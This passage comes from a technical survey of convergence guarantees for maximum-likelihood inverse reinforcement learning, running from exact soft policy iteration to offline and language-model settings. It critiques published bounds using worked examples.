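The bound rises towards 4 while the actual error falls by a factor of almost a million in two steps and then levels off. The recursion allows for a gradient estimate of length 20 at every step, but the expected gradient here is about 0.7. The recursion also ignores the accuracy of soft policy iteration near the optimum.

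Sampling makes the actual error larger, but not enough to close the gap. No pair of trajectories in this example can give an estimate above 4.74, so $\theta$ moves by at most 0.0047 per step. Starting from a nearly optimal policy at $\theta=0$, a step of that size would produce a tracking error of about 0.000008.

The bound on the gradient is looser still. Even with constants that do not depend on the number of states and the best constant step size, the bound requires about $1.6\times10^{16}$ reward steps to guarantee an average squared gradient of 0.0001, which corresponds to a gradient length of 0.01. With expected gradients and a step size of 1, the learner reaches that length in five steps. Its reward goes from 0 to 0.68, 0.87, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, although the long-run bound on the tracking error at that step size is 4,000.

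A learner that sees only one pair of trajectories per step could not use such a large step size, because sampling noise would make the reward fluctuate too much. In this example, noise limits the step size long before gradient bias does. Setting the step size from the theorem's constants would make the run many orders of magnitude too long. A more useful approach is to try a step size, then pause the reward updates until the policy converges. If the estimated gradient changes by little more than its sampling noise, the policy was already keeping up with the reward.

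## Replacing exact policy evaluation with samples or a neural network

The convergence theorem for soft policy iteration assumes that the learner knows the current policy's soft Q-function exactly. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, object that nobody can run such an algorithm without a model of the environment. It needs an exact Q-value for every state and action, and an infinitely long trajectory for each gradient estimate.

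The learner can cut the infinite trajectories short. At $\gamma=0.9$, stopping after 44 steps changes a trajectory's contribution to the gradient by less than 1 percent of that contribution's maximum norm. Errors in the Q-values are a bigger problem, because the learner uses the Q-values to choose the next policy.

### An error that no reward step size removes

Zeng and colleagues allow for such errors in the 2024 version of their analysis. The learner has an estimate $\hat Q_k$ with $\|\hat Q_k-Q_k\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ and makes the new policy proportional to $\exp\hat Q_k$. With a reward step size proportional to $K^{-1/2}$, the bounds on the average policy error and the average squared gradient both become

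$$O(K^{-1/2})+O(\epsilon_{\text{app}}).$$

The evaluation error $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ covers every state and action at every reward step. This is a strong requirement for a neural network, which may be accurate in the states the agent visits and far off elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues suggest using soft Q-learning or soft actor-critic to produce the estimate, but their theorem does not include the work needed to make it accurate.

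The earlier contraction argument shows how the error builds up. Fix the reward, let $Q$ be the soft Q-function of the old policy and $\hat Q$ its estimate, and let $\pi'$ be the softmax of $\hat Q$. One evaluation sweep under $\pi'$ then satisfies

$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi'}Q\;\ge\;\mathcal{T}^{\pi'}\hat Q-\gamma\epsilon_{\text{app}}\;=\;\mathcal{T}\hat Q-\gamma\epsilon_{\text{app}}\;\ge\;\mathcal{T}Q-2\gamma\epsilon_{\text{app}}.$$

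With exact evaluation, sweeps under the new policy never lower the table. Here the first sweep can lower it by $2\gamma\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, the next by a further $2\gamma^2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, and so on. Adding these losses to the tracking recursion gives

$$e_k\;\le\;\gamma e_{k-1}+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_{\text{app}}}{1-\gamma}+4\alpha L_q^2,\qquad\text{with plateau}\quad\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_{\text{app}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4\alpha L_q^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

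A smaller reward step size lowers only the last term. The evaluation error leaves a floor of $180\,\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $19{,}800\,\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

Most of that factor is slack when the evaluation error is small. In the sharper recursion based on the KL divergence, the evaluation error widens the interval of Q-value differences by $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$. With a fixed reward this gives

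$$e_k\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{8(1-\gamma)}\big(e_{k-1}+2\epsilon_{\text{app}}\big)^2.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon_{\text{app}}=0.001$, the linear recursion levels off at 0.18. That is low enough for the quadratic recursion to take over, and the tracking error settles at about $4.5\times10^{-6}$. The gradient is still biased because the learner samples from the softmax of $\hat Q_k$, which can differ from the softmax of $Q_k$ even when $Q_k$ is almost optimal. The bias bound therefore depends on $e_k+\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, and $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ now dominates.

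In the two-state example, suppose the learner always overestimates the Q-value of "go" by 0.05 and underestimates that of "stay" by 0.05. The reward stops changing when the learner's policy matches the expert's, and the true gap between the Q-values is then 0.1 smaller than the expert's gap. For a policy that matches the expert's, the true gap is $0.603\,\theta-0.415$, so the reward settles at $\theta\approx0.83$ instead of 1. More demonstrations or smaller reward steps would not correct this. If the learner overestimated both Q-values by 0.05, the error would cancel in the softmax and the reward would be correct.

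The true gradient at the resting point is about 0.10, twice the evaluation error. The published bound allows a squared gradient proportional to $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, so cutting the evaluation error to a quarter would only halve the bound on the gradient's norm. The inequality that replaces the bias by half its square gives a tighter bound, in which the floor on the squared gradient is proportional to $\epsilon_{\text{app}}^2$. This agrees with the example.

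The learner can lower the error floor by evaluating the policy more accurately as the run goes on. If it evaluates the policy with independent simulated trajectories, halving the evaluation error takes about four times as many trajectories.

### Estimating every Q-value by simulation

Renard and colleagues replace exact evaluation with simulation and count the samples this takes. Their learner has a generative model, which is a simulator that can start in any state with any action. A computer game or a road map can provide this, but a physical robot can't, because it cannot be started in some states, such as halfway through a fall.

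For each state–action pair, the learner runs $n$ trajectories of the current policy. It gives each trajectory a random length $H$ with $\Pr(H\ge t)=\gamma^t$, then adds up the rewards and entropies without discounting. A reward $t$ steps ahead enters the sum with probability $\gamma^t$, so the average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of the discounted total. A trajectory contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ state–action pairs on average. The published formula is biased because it starts the sum one step too early, but this is easy to correct.

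The softmax of these estimates becomes the next policy. The learner also estimates the current policy's feature totals from trajectories that begin in ordinary starting states, and takes a gradient step on the reward weights. The reward is linear, and after each step the learner projects the weights onto the set where their absolute values sum to at most 1. It returns the average of all the weights from the run. A guarantee for this average is more useful than one for a randomly chosen iterate, because the user gets one definite reward.

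The limit on the weights can exclude the expert's reward, so Renard and colleagues define a realizability error $\epsilon_{\text{real}}$. It measures how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour under the most favourable reward in the allowed set. If the expert in the two-state example had $\theta=2$, it would choose "go" with probability 0.683. The closest allowed reward is $\theta=1$, under which the optimal policy is worth 7.91 and the expert's policy 7.68. The realizability error is 0.24. Adding features or allowing larger weights reduces it, but running the algorithm longer does not.

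### Policy tracking plus regret

The proof treats IRL as a game. Let $G(\pi,\theta)$ be the amount by which policy $\pi$ outperforms the expert under reward $\theta$, with entropy included. The policy player maximizes $G$ and the reward player minimizes it. Once the policy player has fully maximized $G$, lowering $G$ is the same as raising the likelihood.

For a fixed policy, $G$ is linear in the reward weights, and the difference in feature totals is its exact gradient. The reward player therefore faces a new linear loss at each step, and projected gradient descent has a standard guarantee for such sequences. For any fixed competitor $\theta^*$ and step size $\eta$,

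$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\big[G(\pi_k,\theta_k)-G(\pi_k,\theta^*)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2.$$

The left side is the regret, the total extra loss from using $\theta_k$ instead of $\theta^*$ at each step. The bound holds because each step either brings the weights closer to $\theta^*$ or adds little regret. With $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the total regret is of order $\sqrt K$, so the average regret is of order $1/\sqrt K$. The policies can come from any source, good or bad, as long as they don't depend on the sampling noise in the current gradient.

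The policy player has to track the optimal policy as the reward changes. Renard and colleagues show that, apart from sampling noise, each update multiplies the gap between the current and optimal values by at most $1-1/\vartheta$, while the change in reward adds a term of order $1/\sqrt K$. The mismatch coefficient $\vartheta$ is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of the share of discounted time the optimal policy spends in a state to the share the current policy spends there.

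Write $\bar\theta$ for the average reward. The argument then takes one line:

$$\max_\pi G(\pi,\bar\theta)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_k\max_\pi G(\pi,\theta_k)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_k G(\pi_k,\theta_k)+O\big(K^{-1/2}\big)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{real}}+O\big(K^{-1/2}\big).$$

The first inequality holds because the optimal value is convex in the reward weights, and the second follows from policy tracking. The last follows from the regret bound with the most favourable allowed reward as the competitor, since no policy can outperform the expert by more than $\epsilon_{\text{real}}$ under that reward. Together, they bound the expert's shortfall under $\bar\theta$. Cutting off demonstrations after $H$ steps adds an error of order $\gamma^H$.

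The likelihood's gradient bias does not appear in this proof, because a policy that is not fully optimized affects the result only through how far its value falls below the optimum. The proof also gives a global guarantee rather than one of reaching a stationary point, but it requires the objective to be convex in the reward parameters, which does not hold for a neural-network reward.

The mismatch coefficient $\vartheta$ can be close to 1 or very large. For a uniform policy at $\theta=0$ in the two-state example, the largest ratio is about 1.07, so one exact update removes at least 93 percent of the gap. In general, the analysis guarantees only that $\vartheta$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ divided by the smallest starting probability of any state. With 300,000 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 3 million, so one exact update is guaranteed to remove almost none of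 the gap.

With such a weak contraction, a poor initial policy could affect the bound for millions of steps. Renard and colleagues avoid this by starting with zero reward and assuming that the initial policy is optimal for it. A uniform policy is optimal at zero reward if every state has the same number of actions. It is not optimal in the two-state example, where state 1 has only one action and the optimal policy at zero reward gives "stay" a higher probability.

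### From a near-optimal expert to a similar policy

Renard and colleagues report that $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ samples are enough to find a reward under which the expert is within $\epsilon+\epsilon_{\text{real}}$ of optimal. They also want the optimal policy for that reward to resemble the expert's. The expert's shortfall is a discounted KL divergence between the two policies, and the KL divergence is at least twice the squared total variation distance. If the expert spends at least a share $d_{\min}$ of its discounted time in every state, then

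$$\max_s\big\|\pi^E(\cdot|s)-\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot|s)\big\|_{TV}^2\;\le\;\frac{1-\gamma}{2\,d_{\min}}\times\text{(expert's shortfall)}.$$

To bring the policies within $\epsilon$ of each other, the shortfall has to fall to order $\epsilon^2$, which raises the sample count to $O(1/\epsilon^4)$. The realizability error leaves a floor proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{real}}}$. The bound is quite tight for the expert with $\theta=2$, where it allows a distance of 0.18 and the actual distance is 0.14. It loosens quickly if the expert rarely visits some states.

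Requiring a policy to be close to the expert's is a stricter test than requiring their feature totals to match. For example, if there is a single state with two actions and one constant feature, every policy has the same feature total. A policy that always takes one action then matches the feature total of an expert that takes each action half the time, even though the total variation distance between the two policies is one half.

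### Noise in the estimated Q-values

The sample counts depend on how the proof treats noise in the estimated Q-values, and that step seems to have a gap. Renard and colleagues drop the noise on the grounds that it averages to zero. This is correct for a policy chosen before the samples are drawn, but the new policy is the softmax of the noisy estimates. It therefore gives more probability to actions whose values were overestimated, which makes the average noise under the new policy positive.

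The effect is large in a simple case with one state, two identical actions, zero reward, $\gamma=0.9$ and a uniform policy. Each future step adds $\log2$ in entropy, so the discounted future total is 6.24. One trajectory of random length estimates this total with a standard deviation of 6.58. Even with 86 trajectories per action, the difference between the two estimated Q-values has a standard deviation of about 1, although the true difference is zero.

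The next policy therefore arbitrarily favours one of the actions, and its value is on average about 0.9 below the optimum of 6.93. The published tracking lemma bounds this gap by a multiple of $1/\sqrt K$, which goes to zero as runs get longer. The actual gap does not go to zero, because the reward step size does not affect the noise.

This noise also distorts the reward. Averaged over the noise, the learner's policy is more random than the softmax of the true Q-values, so the learner has to exaggerate the difference between the actions to match the expert. If the true difference is small and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the learner exaggerates it by about 20 percent.

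When $n$, the number of trajectories per estimate, is large, the value lost to noise falls roughly as $1/n$. A corrected bound would therefore probably contain a term of order $1/n$ in addition to $1/\sqrt K$. To reduce the expert's shortfall to $\epsilon$, $K$ would have to grow as $1/\epsilon^2$ and $n$ as $1/\epsilon$, for a total of $1/\epsilon^3$ samples. The sample count for similar policies would be $1/\epsilon^6$ instead of $1/\epsilon^4$.

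The published count also omits the number of states and actions. With a factor of $2nK/(1-\gamma)$, it covers one Q-value estimate and one feature estimate per reward step, but the algorithm estimates a Q-value for every pair. The expected total is

$$\frac{\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|+1\big)\,nK}{1-\gamma}.$$

For 300,000 states with three actions each, this is 450,000 times the published figure, although the order in $\epsilon$ is unchanged. Renard and colleagues acknowledge that estimating all the values at each step may be infeasible in large problems, that controlling the variance may require large batches, and that their guarantee holds only in expectation.

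The proof also leaves out the features when it converts a change of weights into a change of reward. Correcting this makes the tracking bound grow with the square root of the number of features, instead of shrinking as that number increases. The theorem also has no term for the number of demonstrations, because the proof treats the fitted weights as independent of the data.

Despite these gaps, the approach seems sound for small problems with linear rewards. The user has to increase the batch size with the length of the run and account for the simulations required from every state and action.

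### One temporal-difference step on a neural critic

In continuous state spaces, the learner cannot estimate a separate value for each state. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* instead uses a neural network to estimate the Q-function, with a single sampled update per reward step. The analysis covers continuous states and a finite set of actions, with the reward and Q-function each represented by a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

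The update is a sampled form of soft value iteration. At each reward step, the learner does the following:

1. It samples a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$ from the long-run distribution of the current policy.
2. It computes the temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's current value and a one-step backup:

$$\delta=\hat Q(s,a;W)-r(s,a;\theta)-\gamma\log\sum_{a'}\exp\hat Q(s',a';W).$$

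3. It changes the critic's weights $W$ by $-\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_W\hat Q(s,a;W)$ and projects them back to within a distance $R$ of their random starting values.
4. It averages the critic's weights over all steps so far and uses the softmax of the averaged critic as the policy.
5. It samples one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the policy, and takes a reward step of size $\alpha$.

Because $\hat Q$ approximates the optimal Q-function directly, the learner never evaluates a policy, and each reward step takes little work.

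The analysis assumes ergodicity, as the 2022 theorem does, and that inputs do not cluster near the boundaries where ReLU units switch on and off. The most demanding assumption is that the soft Bellman backup is a contraction when the learner measures errors by their mean square over sampled states and actions.

Discounting guarantees this contraction when error is measured by its largest size over all states and actions, but the contraction can fail when error is measured by its mean square. Suppose the critic's value for one action is far higher than for the others, but the sampling policy takes that action only 10 percent of the time. An error of 1 in that action's value has a root-mean-square size of 0.32, yet it changes the soft maximum by almost 1. The contraction would then hold only for $\gamma$ below 0.32.

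The theorem sets $\alpha=\alpha_0K^{-\sigma}$ and, for long runs, $\eta=K^{-3/4}$. It bounds the average squared gradient by

$$O(K^{-\sigma})+O(K^{-1+\sigma})+O(K^{-1/8})+O\big(m^{-1/2}+R^{3/2}m^{-1/2}+R^{5/4}m^{-1/4}\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden units. The best rate in $K$ is $K^{-1/8}$, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many steps. Reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes $O(\epsilon^{-8})$ steps, or $10^{16}$ at $\epsilon=0.01$ before constants. Here $\epsilon$ measures the squared gradient, and for the gradient's length the count becomes $O(\epsilon^{-16})$.

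The paper also analyses a nested version with a rate of $K^{-1/4}$. The number of critic updates per reward step starts at two and increases by one each step, so $K$ reward steps take about $K^2/2$ critic updates. To reach accuracy $\epsilon$, the nested version needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ reward steps and $\epsilon^{-8}$ critic updates, while the single loop needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ of each. According to these bounds, the single loop saves no critic updates and requires far more trajectories.

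### The step sizes are the wrong way round

The paper recommends $\sigma=1/8$ (printed with a minus sign), which makes the reward step much larger than the critic step, the reverse of what a two-timescale method needs. In a run of a million steps with $\alpha_0=1$, the reward step would be 0.18 and the critic step 0.00003, a ratio of more than 5,000. Any $\sigma$ between 1/8 and 7/8 gives the same stated rate, but the reward step is smaller than the critic step only if $\sigma$ exceeds 3/4.

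This problem does not appear in the proof because the bound on the critic's error omits the reward step size. The bound must be wrong, since a faster-moving reward is harder to track. The mistake is in a step that bounds the decrease in squared distance to the best critic weights by the squared length of the update. If an update of length 1 reduces the distance from 10 to 9, the squared distance falls by 19, which exceeds the supposed bound of 1.

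A more standard argument would add up the squared distances to the moving target, which adds a term of order $\alpha/\eta$ to the squared critic error. If the best critic weights change smoothly with the reward, the critic's error would be of order

$$\Big(\frac{1}{K\eta}+\eta+\frac{\alpha}{\eta}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The step sizes $\eta=K^{-2/5}$ and $\alpha=K^{-4/5}$ would then give a squared-gradient rate of $K^{-1/5}$, apart from the network error. It therefore seems possible to achieve the claimed rate of $K^{-1/8}$, and even improve on it, with different step sizes.

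Such a repair would still have to account for the averaging of the critic's weights. The proof bounds the error of the latest critic, but the policy uses the average of the weights since the start of the run. If the best weights moved at a steady pace and the latest critic tracked them perfectly, the average would lag behind by half the distance covered so far. The proof also uses a mean-square error over sampled pairs to bound the largest policy error anywhere, which does not work in a continuous state space. A bound on the gradient bias might avoid this problem by comparing the states the two policies visit.

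### What a very wide network buys

The paper uses overparameterization, meaning a very wide network, to try to rule out the poor stationary points of neural-network rewards. In the usual theory of wide networks, training changes each hidden unit so little that almost every unit stays active on the same inputs. The network is then nearly a linear function of its weights, with random features fixed at the start.

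The paper uses this to extend the global optimality of the linear case to wide networks. It argues that, for a fixed policy, the objective is concave in the reward weights up to an error of order $m^{-1/2}$, and concludes that the algorithm finds the globally optimal reward. This conclusion is stronger than the stationary-point guarantee of Zeng and colleagues, but the details of the scaling undermine it.

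The paper defines the network's output as the sum over its hidden units divided by $m$:

$$r(x;\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\max(0,\theta_j^\top x),\qquad b_j\in\{-1,1\},\quad\|x\|=1.$$

With this scaling, the reward's gradient has norm at most $1/\sqrt m$, and the likelihood's gradient at most $2/(\sqrt m(1-\gamma))$. For a million hidden units and $\gamma=0.9$, the second bound is 0.02 for every reward, including the random one before training. Its square, 0.0004, is below the theorem's width term of $m^{-1/2}=0.001$, so an untrained network already meets the stationarity guarantee.

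The small gradient also doesn't imply that the likelihood is nearly optimal. The weights have to move at least $\sqrt m$ to change the reward of any state and action by 1. The likelihood gap can be as large as the gradient times the distance to the optimum, and the product of $1/\sqrt m$ and $\sqrt m$ is a constant that doesn't shrink with width. A movement of $\sqrt m$ shared among $m$ units also changes each unit's weights by about 1, which is roughly the length of its initial weight vector. The units then switch on and off for different inputs than before, so the linear approximation no longer applies.

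The critic has the same difficulty. Its weights stay within distance $R$ of their starting point, so its values can change by at most $R/\sqrt m$. If $R$ stays fixed as the network grows, the critic stays close to zero and the policy close to uniform. If $R$ grows like $\sqrt m$, the critic can represent ordinary Q-values, but the width term $R^{5/4}m^{-1/4}$ grows like $m^{3/8}$. With a million units, this term is about 178, ignoring constants.

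Another result gives a formula for the number of demonstrations needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the true likelihood, and this number shrinks as $1/m^2$. With 1,000 hidden units, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives less than a tenth of one trajectory.

Dividing by $\sqrt m$, as parts of the paper's appendix do, would avoid these particular problems, because the weights could then change the reward by a fixed amount while each unit barely moved. But approximate concavity would need a different proof, since the current one relies on every gradient being of order $1/\sqrt m$. The global-optimality claim is plausible for sufficiently wide networks with this standard scaling, but the paper's proof does not establish it.

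Even a correct theorem of this kind would describe networks unlike the ones people train. When the hidden units' weights barely change, the network only reweights its initial random features, whereas ordinary networks learn new features, which is much of the reason for using them. The reward networks in the paper's experiments have two hidden layers of 64 units. At that width, $m^{-1/4}$ is 0.35, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 100 million units.

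### Exact improvement with random rewards

In a more recent analysis, *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) keep the exact policy update but change the reward model. They infer a probability distribution of rewards for each state and action, which lets them describe an expert who avoids a place where the reward is good on average but unreliable. Their policy maximizes entropy plus a risk measure, which in most of their experiments is the average of the worst 5 percent of returns.

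The reward objective compares whole distributions of returns. At each level of return, it penalizes the reward model to the extent that the expert is more likely than the learner to fall below that level, and it sums these penalties over all levels. The convergence analysis assumes that the learner performs the risk-sensitive policy improvement exactly. Under this assumption, the tracking recursion is the same as for ordinary rewards, with the parameters of the reward distribution in place of $\theta$. With a suitable step size, the average squared gradient falls as $K^{-1/2}$. The practical algorithm instead trains a neural critic and takes gradient steps on the policy, so the theorem does not account for the critic's evaluation error.

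The recursion rests on a questionable step. Wu and colleagues treat the softmax policy as optimal, but the Bellman operator in their proof has no entropy bonus, and without one a softmax policy is generally not optimal. In addition, the inequality that should compare the new policy's error with the old policy's has the new policy on both sides. It is safest to treat the contraction as a condition on the policy update that still needs proof.

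Even a valid recursion would not be enough to bound the gradient bias. In maximum-likelihood IRL, the reward gradient depends on the policy only through the states and actions it visits, so a small tracking error implies a small bias. The distributional objective, however, depends on the whole distribution of returns, so an analysis has to prove or assume a separate link between critic error and gradient error. The envelope theorem does not help either, because the policy is trained to maximize a risk measure and the reward is trained to minimize a different quantity. Changes in the policy can then have a first-order effect on the reward objective, so a point where the gradient is zero with the policy held fixed may not be a stationary point of the full two-level problem.

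The table compares the published guarantees. Its last column includes errors that the theorems omit.

| Analysis | Inner update | Access to the environment | Reward class | Published guarantee | What more reward steps do not remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2022 | One exact soft policy iteration | Exact Q-values and infinite trajectories | Smooth functions with bounded gradients | Average squared gradient of order $K^{-1/2}$ | Nothing, if $\alpha$ shrinks with the planned run length |
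| Zeng and colleagues, 2024 | Softmax of an estimated Q-function | Q-values within $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ everywhere | Smooth functions with bounded gradients | Average squared gradient of order $K^{-1/2}$, plus a floor | Evaluation error |
| Renard and colleagues | Softmax of simulated Q-values | Simulator that starts in any state with any action | Linear, with bounded weights | Expert's shortfall of order $K^{-1/2}$, plus a floor | Realizability error, cut-off demonstrations and, with a fixed batch size, noise in the Q-values |
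| *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* | One temporal-difference step on a neural critic | Samples from the current policy's long-run distribution | Very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer | Average squared gradient of order $K^{-1/8}$, plus width terms | Network approximation error |
| Wu and colleagues | Exact risk-sensitive policy improvement | Exact risk-sensitive Q-values | Distributions that change smoothly with their parameters | Average squared gradient of order $K^{-1/2}$ | Evaluation error in the practical algorithm |

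## Working from a fixed dataset or with a language model

The algorithms so far assume the learner can try out its policy in the real environment or in a faithful simulator. A hospital that wants to infer how its doctors weigh risks can't test a half-trained policy on patients, so it has to work from records. For a language model, the environment is simple because choosing a word adds it to the text, but the number of possible responses is enormous. Each setting changes the inner problem and therefore the errors that remain.

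### Planning inside a learned model

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, adapt ML-IRL to fixed data. The learner has expert trajectories and a separate set of transitions $(s,a,s')$, which may come from much worse policies. It fits a model $\hat P$ of the dynamics to the transitions and maximizes the usual likelihood $L(\theta)$ of the expert's trajectories, but $\pi_\theta$ is now the best policy inside the model:

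$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,\hat P)}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\tilde r_t+\mathcal{H}_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the policy's entropy in the state at step $t$, and $\tilde r_t$ is the reward at that step plus a penalty $U(s_t,a_t)$. The penalty is negative where the model $\hat P$ is uncertain, which keeps the policy away from those states and actions. In one version, several neural networks each predict a Gaussian distribution for the next state, and the penalty becomes more negative as the largest predicted spread increases.

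The algorithm again alternates between one soft policy iteration, which uses an estimated Q-function, and one reward step, which compares an expert trajectory with one from the new policy. The learner now evaluates its policy and samples trajectories from it inside $\hat P$, using $r+U$ as the reward for planning.

The convergence theorem gives the same bounds, $O(K^{-1/2})+O(\epsilon_{\text{app}})$, as for ML-IRL with an evaluation error. The assumptions are also the same, except that ergodicity must now hold in the learned model. The tracking recursion is unchanged because the soft Bellman operator is a contraction for any transition probabilities and $U$ does not depend on $\theta$. The learner can also simulate $\hat P$ from any state any number of times, so it can reduce the evaluation error with more computation and no new data.

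### The error that the learned model leaves

The gradient in this theorem belongs to a surrogate for the likelihood. The expert moves through the real dynamics $P$, while the soft values come from $\hat P$, so the values of later states no longer cancel exactly:

$$L(\theta)=\hat L(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^E}\Big[\sum_{s'}V_\theta(s')\big(\hat P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big)\Big],$$

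$$\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi^E,P)}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\eta}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

Here $d^E$ is the expert's discounted visitation distribution. If no soft value exceeds $C_v$ in size, then

$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)|\le\frac{\gamma C_v}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^E}\big\|P(\cdot|s,a)-\hat P(\cdot|s,a)\big\|_1.$$

Only the state–action pairs that the expert visits appear in this bound, so the data need not cover the rest. Let $\Omega$ be the set of those pairs and $\mathcal{S}^E$ the set of states the expert visits. For a finite problem, Zeng and colleagues show that the best reward under the surrogate comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest likelihood, with probability $1-\delta$, if the transitions are spread over $\Omega$ and number at least

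$$\frac{4\gamma^2C_v^2c^2\,|\Omega|\,|\mathcal{S}^E|}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{|\Omega|}{\delta},$$

where $c$ depends on $\delta$. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many transitions. $C_v$ can itself be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, in which case the count grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$.

Smaller reward steps do not reduce this error. In the two-state example, suppose "go" always reaches state 1, but the fitted model gives it only a 90 percent chance of doing so and otherwise leaves the agent in state 0. To match the expert's 3.298 discounted visits to state 1 in this model, the learner has to choose "go" with probability 0.608 instead of 0.547. The reward that makes this optimal is $\theta\approx1.47$, almost 50 percent too high. The likelihood at this reward is only about 0.05 below its maximum, so a large reward error can lower the likelihood only slightly.

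The likelihood itself peaks at $\theta\approx1.02$, where the policy matches the expert's choices instead of its visits, so most of the error here comes from dropping the mismatch term. The learner could estimate that term's gradient by also running its policy in $\hat P$ from later states of the expert's trajectories, but this takes more simulation, and the likelihood may no longer be concave.

The theorem compares the fitted reward with the best reward given $\hat P$ and $U$, which may differ from the expert's reward. The penalty can also distort the fitted reward. Both $L$ and $\hat L$ depend on $r$ and $U$ only through their sum, so a sufficiently flexible reward model can cancel the penalty by raising the reward wherever $U$ is negative. The fitted policy is then the same as without a penalty, but anyone who reuses the reward in another environment without $U$ will have a reward that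 is too high where the data were sparse.

For linear rewards, Zeng and colleagues prove that every stationary point of the surrogate is a global optimum. They describe the surrogate as non-concave and use a saddle-point argument, but the earlier proof of concavity still applies, because $U$ does not depend on $\theta$.

Their experiments used simulated robots, 5,000 expert demonstrations and transition datasets from a standard benchmark called D4RL. The scores are average returns over six random seeds:

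| Robot | Medium data | Medium-replay data | Medium-expert data | Better of two imitation baselines | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

The medium-expert data cover the expert's states best and give the highest scores, as the theory predicts. The imitation baselines, behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, used only the expert demonstrations, so part of the new method's advantage over them comes from having extra data. CLARE, another model-based IRL method, scored below 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but between 2,888 and 3,350 on Hopper. The new method was never the best on Hopper and came last there with the medium data.

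In another test, the learner used the reward fitted on medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then trained a policy on them. This policy did about as well as one learned by running IRL directly on the medium-replay data, which is some evidence that the reward transfers between datasets. Both datasets come from the same robot, though, so the test provides little evidence about whether the reward would transfer if the dynamics changed.

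### When a whole response is one action

A language model can be treated as a policy that picks one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Many papers simplify this by treating the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action. The inner problem then becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y;\theta)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

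The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The same calculation that gave the softmax policy for a single state gives

$$\pi_\theta(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\big(r(x,y;\theta)/\beta\big)}{Z_\theta(x)},$$

where $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

The episode ends after the response, so an action's Q-value is its reward and does not depend on the current policy. One exact policy update therefore reaches the optimum from any starting point, and a warm start is unnecessary in theory. This is the case $\gamma=0$ in the tracking recursion, where each update removes the whole error.

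The exact update is infeasible in practice because $Z_\theta(x)$ sums over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{511}$ responses of 100 tokens. The learner instead uses sampled responses to train a network that approximates $\pi_\theta$. Treating each token as an action would not avoid the problem, because the soft Q-value of a token depends on every possible continuation.

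The resulting gradient bias is easy to bound. If the network's policy is $\pi$, its inner objective falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\theta)$. The likelihood gradient is $1/\beta$ times the difference between the expert's and the optimal policy's average $\nabla r$. If $\nabla r$ is never longer than $L_r$, the earlier inequality between KL divergence and total variation distance gives

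$$\|b\|\le\frac{L_r}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{shortfall}}{\beta}}.$$

The planning horizon and the number of possible responses do not appear in this bound. However, the shortfall must be very small to guarantee that the two policies are close. At $\beta=0.1$, a shortfall of 0.01 still allows them to differ by 0.22 in total variation. The learner also can't measure the shortfall directly, because that would require $Z_\theta(x)$.

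### Many reward steps for each policy update

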